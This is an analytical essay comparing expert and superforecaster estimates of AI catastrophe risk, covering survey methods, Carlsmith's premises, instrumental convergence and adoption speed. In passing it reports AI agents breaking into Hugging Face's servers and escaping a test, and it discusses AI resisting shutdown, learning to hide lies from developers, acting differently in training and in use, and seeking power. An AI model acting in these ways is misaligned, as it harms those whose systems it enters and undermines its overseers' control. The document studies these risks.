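Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a 4% risk of catastrophe. If new evidence raises their estimate to 60%, the risk rises to 6.8%, so a large change of mind about AI progress adds less than three percentage points. Even certainty that progress will be rapid raises the risk only to 10%.

It is harder to establish how likely the panel considers each scenario. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for "moderate" progress. But the experts were estimating what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, not how likely each one was. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 60% chance that nobody will could reasonably answer 40% (the average) or 0% (the most likely result). The Institute first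 reported the answers as probabilities, then reworded its report after critics pointed out the difference.

If we treat the answers as rough probabilities anyway, the overall risk depends heavily on the risk in the moderate scenario, which the Institute's summary of the ninth survey doesn't report. The overall risk is 3.8% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 7.8% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. Moving w from 25% to 60% changes the overall risk by less than this difference of 4 percentage points.

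The weights are also out of date. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI is already ahead of the slow scenario in software and mathematics. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match people at physical work, and these results are weak evidence about robots. If AI outperformed the best mathematicians but couldn't do household repairs, none of the panel's scenarios would fit well.

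Another problem is that the 2% and the 10% are medians, and putting medians into the formula doesn't give the median expert's overall estimate. Three imaginary experts show why:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Expert B | 2% | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| Expert C | 5% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Median of each column | 2% | 10% | 50% | 9% |

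The formula gives 6% for the medians in the first three columns, but the median of the experts' actual estimates is 9%. The formula could equally give a figure that is too high. To avoid this error, the Institute would have to calculate each expert's overall risk before taking the median.

The gap between 2% and 10% doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. Rapid progress might go together with fierce competition and weak regulation, which would raise the risk at any speed. It also gives the world more years of exposure to very capable AI before 2100. In the panel's eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Slow progress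 to 2030 may therefore only postpone the dangerous systems. Any safety gained from the delay would depend on how people used the extra time, and the panel's figures don't separate that effect from the other differences between slow and rapid progress.

### Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and ran from June to October. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

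| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction eight times as likely. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe (4%) about twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when asked how to spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, on preventing such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

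Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for explaining their reasoning well. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that an AI might attack to avoid being switched off, or might use up resources people need, and that it would only have to succeed once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

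The superforecasters might simply have expected powerful AI to arrive later. A follow-up survey tested this by telling participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070:

| Extinction risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, with no assumption about progress | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Risk if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

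The medians in the top row are lower than in the tournament because they cover only people who answered the follow-up. Both groups raised their estimates by a factor of three to four and a half, which is similar to LEAP's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress. But most of the disagreement remained. Even when both groups assumed the same technology, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was six times the other group's.

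### A second attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller follow-up study on AI alone, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

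The concerned group and the sceptics estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small convergence came from outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

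Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

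Many sceptics thought AI was dangerous, but not soon. They expected it to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, while the concerned group expected this by 2045. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30% for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

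Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That is very little for one of the best questions, but there is a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of their estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a result that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. The opposite result, which this person considers 80% likely, must then raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 =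 25.

Answers to many questions about AI capabilities, and about AI's near-term effect on the economy, would have done little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. The trends of 2026 would therefore probably not have brought them together, however steep they became. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers are closer to that kind of evidence, but they broke in to finish a task, which falls far short of copying themselves and resisting shutdown.

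These disagreements rested on different comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the arrival of humans, which was soon followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Neither comparison fits very well, because earlier technologies did not plan or pursue goals, and the large mammals did not build the humans who displaced them. Without a closer precedent, careful people who start from different comparisons can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

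### When AI researchers expected faster progress

The largest survey of AI researchers also suggests that a faster pace doesn't necessarily lead people to expect worse results. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked about the long-run effect on humanity.

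The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of reaching this level moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median probability for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The wording of the question partly explains why these estimates didn't rise. It told respondents to assume that such machines would exist and set no deadline, so expecting them sooner was not in itself a reason to give a higher estimate. But the estimates should still have risen if researchers had thought that less time to prepare made disaster much more likely.

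When Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current pace. LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk. The two results are compatible because someone can think faster progress is more dangerous and still prefer it for its benefits to medicine or economic growth.

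People who work on preventing AI catastrophes give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, most of them leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. This survey's question was broader than the others because it included disempowerment without extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

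Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Even within this group, people with the same view of AI progress gave very different estimates of the danger.

### How experts rated competition

Most surveys cover AI as a whole, so they don't show how much danger people attribute to racing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about competition separately in MIT's study, reported in full in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see other people's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about,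 the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

"Competitive dynamics" meant a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest of the 24 risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, both if organisations and governments carry on as they are and if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

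| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The risk from competition falls the most, by more than half. That is surprisingly hopeful, given that in the economists' models a race is hard to stop unless the rules change for everyone. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of practical efforts short, so some experts may have imagined a binding international agreement while others imagined better testing. The rows also overlap, because a race usually does harm by causing one of the other problems, such as the release of a system with dangerous capabilities, so adding them up would count the same disaster more than once.

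The study's percentages look far higher than those from other surveys because its threshold for catastrophe is low enough for a purely financial loss to meet. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the top figure as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". Readers could easily have taken that for a forecast of millions of deaths. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of more than 10% of humanity dying by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

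The Delphi study is reasonable evidence that people who study AI risks take racing seriously, but it can't show how much of the danger would disappear without racing. Experts rated only subjects they had expertise in, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own field.

### Who answered and what they were asked

Most of the headline figures describe different outcomes or different kinds of people:

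| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 12% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
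| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | None | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar harm, from competition alone | 2030 | 16.6% |

The two groups in the 2023 collaboration were chosen because they disagreed, so their figures show how far apart informed people can be, not what a typical expert thinks. The summit attendees also selected themselves, since people who consider AI harmless rarely work on preventing it from causing a catastrophe. LEAP and the survey of AI researchers drew on broader groups. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, but they checked whether the most worried people had been more willing to answer and found no large effect.

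In that survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Perhaps thinking about the problem reveals how serious it is, or perhaps people who are already worried spend more time thinking about it. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the specialists more and the second a reason to trust them less, but the survey results aren't enough to determine which is right.

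Wording can matter as much as expertise. Grace and colleagues asked one random group about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. They asked another group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. This narrower scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, yet slightly more respondents (51%) gave it at least a 10% chance.

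Other effects of wording are very large. The researchers put even odds on machines being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. In a separate experiment, college graduates gave a median estimate of extinction risk of 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Experts are probably less easily swayed because they have more practice with small probabilities. Still, the format of the question can determine the answer of a respondent who has no settled opinion about whether the risk is 1% or one in a million.

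### Whether good forecasters can judge this risk

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or so. Nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about a new technology several decades ahead, or about an event that has never happened.

Forecasts for 2100 can't yet be checked for accuracy, so the 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. High scorers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, though the latter figure comes from only five people. The method may identify people who weigh evidence well, but it may also favour people who know their colleagues. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members had often discussed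 forecasts with one another. They scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted the experts' answers equally well.

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that will be only weak evidence for a 2% forecast over a 10% forecast. The first gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it a 90% chance, so the result favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five.

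By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. It also reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that participants had underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks, superforecasters more than experts.

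The same thing has happened to LEAP's experts:

| Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 75% on the main tiers of FrontierMath by 2030 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | AI solved one in 2026 |
| By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success | A preview of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed |

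These errors all go in the same direction, which is a good reason to put more weight on rapid progress than the panel did in 2025, at least for mental work. The panel has moved a little that way on its own. Its experts' average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9.

Forecasters who were wrong about AI capabilities are not necessarily wrong about catastrophe. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Correcting a mistake about the pace of AI could therefore make their estimate about four times as high, but it would still be half of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

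The rest of the gap depends on whether very capable AI would try to harm people, or help someone else do it, and whether anyone could stop it. We can't judge who is right about that from the forecasters' record on benchmarks. People who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics may also have underestimated how dangerous it could become, but they may be right that killing a tenth of humanity is far harder than any mathematics problem.

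## Estimates that break the risk into steps

A survey answer of 2% or 10% doesn't show which part of the argument a forecaster doubts, so some researchers split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. In the best-known estimate of this kind, treating capability growth and the incentives behind it as certain raises the risk only from about 5% to about 10%. These two trends matter more if fast progress also makes the later steps more likely, which is plausible but unmeasured.

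### Carlsmith's six premises

The estimate in Carlsmith's 2021 report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
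|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Harmful failures: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
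| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Existential outcome: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The running product after each step is also a forecast. The table gives a 14% chance of failures that cost over $1 trillion, roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Most of these failures would not lead to disempowerment.

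To explain why anyone would use a dangerous AI system, Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees smarter than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a good chance. Even people who knew this would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, especially if rivals were already using theirs.

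The 5% estimate is very unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. This figure has no deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

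### What certainty about the trends changes

By late 2026 there was little reason left to doubt the first two premises. AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan. This weakens the main reason for the 20% doubt about incentives, which was that collections of specialised systems, none of them able to plan, might do most of the useful work.

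Setting the feasibility and incentives premises to 100% gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Better evidence on those two premises can't raise the estimate further. The next table keeps both at 100% and changes the later premises, using illustrative values.

| Assumption | Alignment difficulty | Harmful failures | Disempowerment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later premises unchanged | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
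| Less time to solve alignment | 60% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| Less time to respond to failures as well | 60% | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| AI helps to solve alignment | 25% | 65% | 40% | 6% |

A group of superforecasters who reviewed the report in May 2023 show how little agreement about the trends can settle:

| Premise | Report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
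| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Harmful failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential outcome | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters took the trends more seriously than the report did and expected alignment to be harder. Multiplying the first three rows gives 42% for them and 21% for the report, but multiplying the last three gives 0.5% and 25%, a fiftyfold difference. They thought people would usually stop a misbehaving AI, and that losing power to AI might not be an existential catastrophe. If they were certain of the trends, their estimate would be only about 1.4 times as high.

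### Whether fast progress leaves too little time

Fast progress can bring dangerous systems sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. It can also shorten the time between the first clear warnings and the arrival of systems that people can't control.

Carlsmith's estimates depend partly on how much time there is before dangerous systems arrive. He put the chance that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress. He expected a good number of warnings before any failure that caused a trillion dollars of damage, and he thought such a failure was less likely to lead to human disempowerment if AI improved slowly. All three reasons are weaker if dangerous systems arrive in the late 2020s after a few months of very rapid improvement.

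The main counterargument is that AI can speed up safety research too. If AI doubles the speed of both capability and safety research, developers can do the same amount of safety work in half the time. Researchers may also learn more from a year of studying a powerful model than from a decade of guessing what one would be like. On this view, if powerful AI arrives earlier, preparation falls by much less than the time available for it.

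In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith agrees that automated safety research is very important, because human researchers are too few and too slow. But he argues that the time AI systems have to do this research still matters. Faster research also wouldn't speed up some kinds of preparation. For example, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it.

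AI may also help safety research less than it helps capability research. Developers can use pretraining loss to check quickly whether a new method improves text prediction, but they have no comparable score for how a model would behave in a situation too dangerous to test. Claude Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance at picking the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred, which doesn't suggest that AI is ready to direct safety research.

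The plan also depends on AI systems whose work people may be unable to check. According to Carlsmith, the best available plan for superintelligence is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem, even though those systems might be undermining the effort. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and his criticism applied to its plan as well as other companies'. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has similarly admitted that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

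More time helps only if people use it to reduce the risk. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. Warning signs in AI systems could also fade before anyone fixes the cause. If developers penalise a model each time they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't catch. More capable systems would then seem safer than they are. These problems cast doubt on whether slow progress would be safe, but they don't imply that fast progress would be just as safe.

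Delay also has drawbacks, because it would postpone a safe superintelligence that might cure diseases and reduce other threats. If ten more years of preparation lowered alignment difficulty from 60% to 40%, and both trends were certain, the total risk would fall from 14.8% to 9.9%, or about half a percentage point per year of delay. Carlsmith roughly estimates the background risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year. If superintelligence would remove both risks, the delay would be worthwhile for humanity's long-term survival, but not for someone who cared only about their own survival. He expects at least the first few years of delay to reduce the risk by more than this, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

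Fast progress probably raises the probabilities of the later steps, because laws, institutions and trust can't speed up as much as software. The size of the increase is a guess. Setting the probability for alignment difficulty at 45% would give a total risk of 11%, and setting it at 75% would give 19%.

### Whether multiplying many steps misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find it hard to imagine that those steps have happened, and forgetting to do so can make the overall estimate far too low.

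Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step alone will give it 50% and multiply to get 12.5%. The true chance of all three is 36.5% (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³). If one step happens, that is evidence that alignment is probably hard, which makes the other steps much more likely.

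The superforecasters' figures may show a related problem. Their six probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, so the product alone would understate the group's view by a factor of five. Like survey medians, a group's figures for separate premises needn't multiply to its overall figure.

The number of steps can matter too. If ten steps to catastrophe each deserve 99%, their combined probability is about 90%, but a cautious person who never goes above 90% for any step will get about 35%. If the steps are instead things that must go right to avoid catastrophe, the same caution raises the estimated risk. For example, if survival requires four successes and each gets 80%, the chance of survival is only about 41%.

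Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that there are many ways to fail and that survival requires a long list of successes. Soares's own version multiplied three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, to get 77%. The number of steps alone cannot explain such a large difference from 5%. Soares thought that both alignment failure and the disaster following from it were almost certain.

Carlsmith acknowledges these problems but replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a three-step version and one phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and both gave about the same estimate. The agreement is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

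A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Even then, his estimate excludes disasters that don't involve AI seeking power, such as a group of people using AI to seize control of a country.

The page *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of eleven steps, which gave 37.5%. That seemed too high to the author, who adjusted for possible biases and reached 3.38%. A year later the figure was 17.42%. The adjustment reduced the first estimate by a factor of eleven, so the author's general sense of what was reasonable mattered at least as much as the steps.

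### Whether AI systems would seek power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

Even if more power would help an agent, the agent may not try to get it. More power would help a toddler or a toad get what it wants, but neither will try to overthrow humanity. An attempt to take power can also fail and leave the agent worse off. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems are likely to seek power, but Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

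This objection affects the estimate far more than doubts about the trends do. If harmful failures have a 10% chance instead of 65%, the total risk is only 1.5% even when both trends are certain.

Carlsmith has conceded that instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report. He still thinks human behaviour is a reason for concern, since many people seize power when it is easy to get and nothing restrains them. How easily an AI could seize power is therefore crucial. An AI that could take over in many ways with little risk of failure would have much more reason to try than one that would probably get caught.

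The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper. The agents gained unauthorized access because it helped with their task, as a weak version of instrumental convergence predicts. But they sought information and did not try to gain lasting control over people. The incident makes small, temporary grabs for access look likely, but it does not establish the strong version.

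Thorstad also doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, and argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea relies on implausible assumptions about growth. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but it doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Carlsmith's six premises don't require an intelligence explosion. If Thorstad is right about self-improvement, the main effect is more time to prepare.

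### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators have to be satisfied.

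On this view, a model that scores very well on tests can't do much damage until people give it responsibility, and they will do that slowly enough to notice and fix problems. If this halved both the chance of harmful failures and the chance of disempowerment, the estimate that treats both trends as certain would fall from 10% to 2.5%.

In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan cited an admission by OpenAI's chief executive that less than 1% of people with free ChatGPT accounts, and less than 7% of paying customers, were using the company's reasoning models on a given day. This shows that people can ignore a better model for months. But a company can end that kind of delay by changing a default setting, and it can't speed up adoption in a hospital or a power grid that way.

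Evidence from 2026 supports the argument as it applies to ordinary businesses. AI advanced enormously, but McKinsey's survey found no rise in the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits. This is arguably what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The argument for slow adoption is much weaker for AI companies themselves, because they can use a new model at once and have strong reasons to do so. Narayanan doesn't expect AI that improves AI to be an exception, but Anthropic reports that the share of its research work led by Claude rose from almost none to over a quarter in six months. Armed forces may not wait decades either, since the US Department of War agreed in May to put leading companies' AI systems on its classified networks.

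Some harm doesn't depend on adoption. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. A criminal wouldn't need to get a regulator's approval or reorganise an office before using a powerful model. Slow adoption by careful organisations may even increase the risk if it leaves defenders with older tools than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor gained supporters after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because one product is weak evidence of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't lose them supporters, though this applies less well to a whole year of rapid progress. The guide also says that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them, which makes it hard to say what would change anyone's mind. A useful test would be how quickly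 hospitals, banks and armies let AI act without a person checking each decision.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They may want that, but their wish isn't evidence about how fast, for example, a hospital adopts new software.

### Looking for barriers instead of probabilities

Sienicki and Sienicki also break catastrophe into stages, by asking which barriers would have to fail. In their illustrative sequence, these are technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery. They decline to put a probability on extinction or to multiply the same factors for every kind of disaster.

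Different disasters require different safeguards. Misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, so aligning the system better with its user's wishes would not prevent it. People could also lose power without any sudden disaster if they handed over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way of taking them back, and containing an escaped system would not prevent that.

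The barriers can also fail together. A single AI company may align a model, test it and secure it against escape. If competition makes that company hurry, all three barriers could weaken at once, raising the risk at several stages even if each seems well protected on its own.

This analysis can't establish whether the risk is 1% or 20%, but it is better than a single percentage for finding out what needs fixing. Steps with probabilities are useful for locating disagreements. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% and Carlsmith put it at 5%, and the breakdown shows that they differed over what happens after developers have built dangerous systems. A survey would have shown only the two totals.

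Breaking the risk into steps also makes it easier to link evidence to the claim it supports. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and adds a precondition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well in training but not in use, and researchers can test today's models for it.

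The probabilities for the six steps are still guesses, made with the same kind of judgement that people use in surveys, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about humanity losing power. Researchers have good data on feasibility and incentives, but it can now add little to the estimate. They have almost no data on disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure was eight times the superforecasters'.
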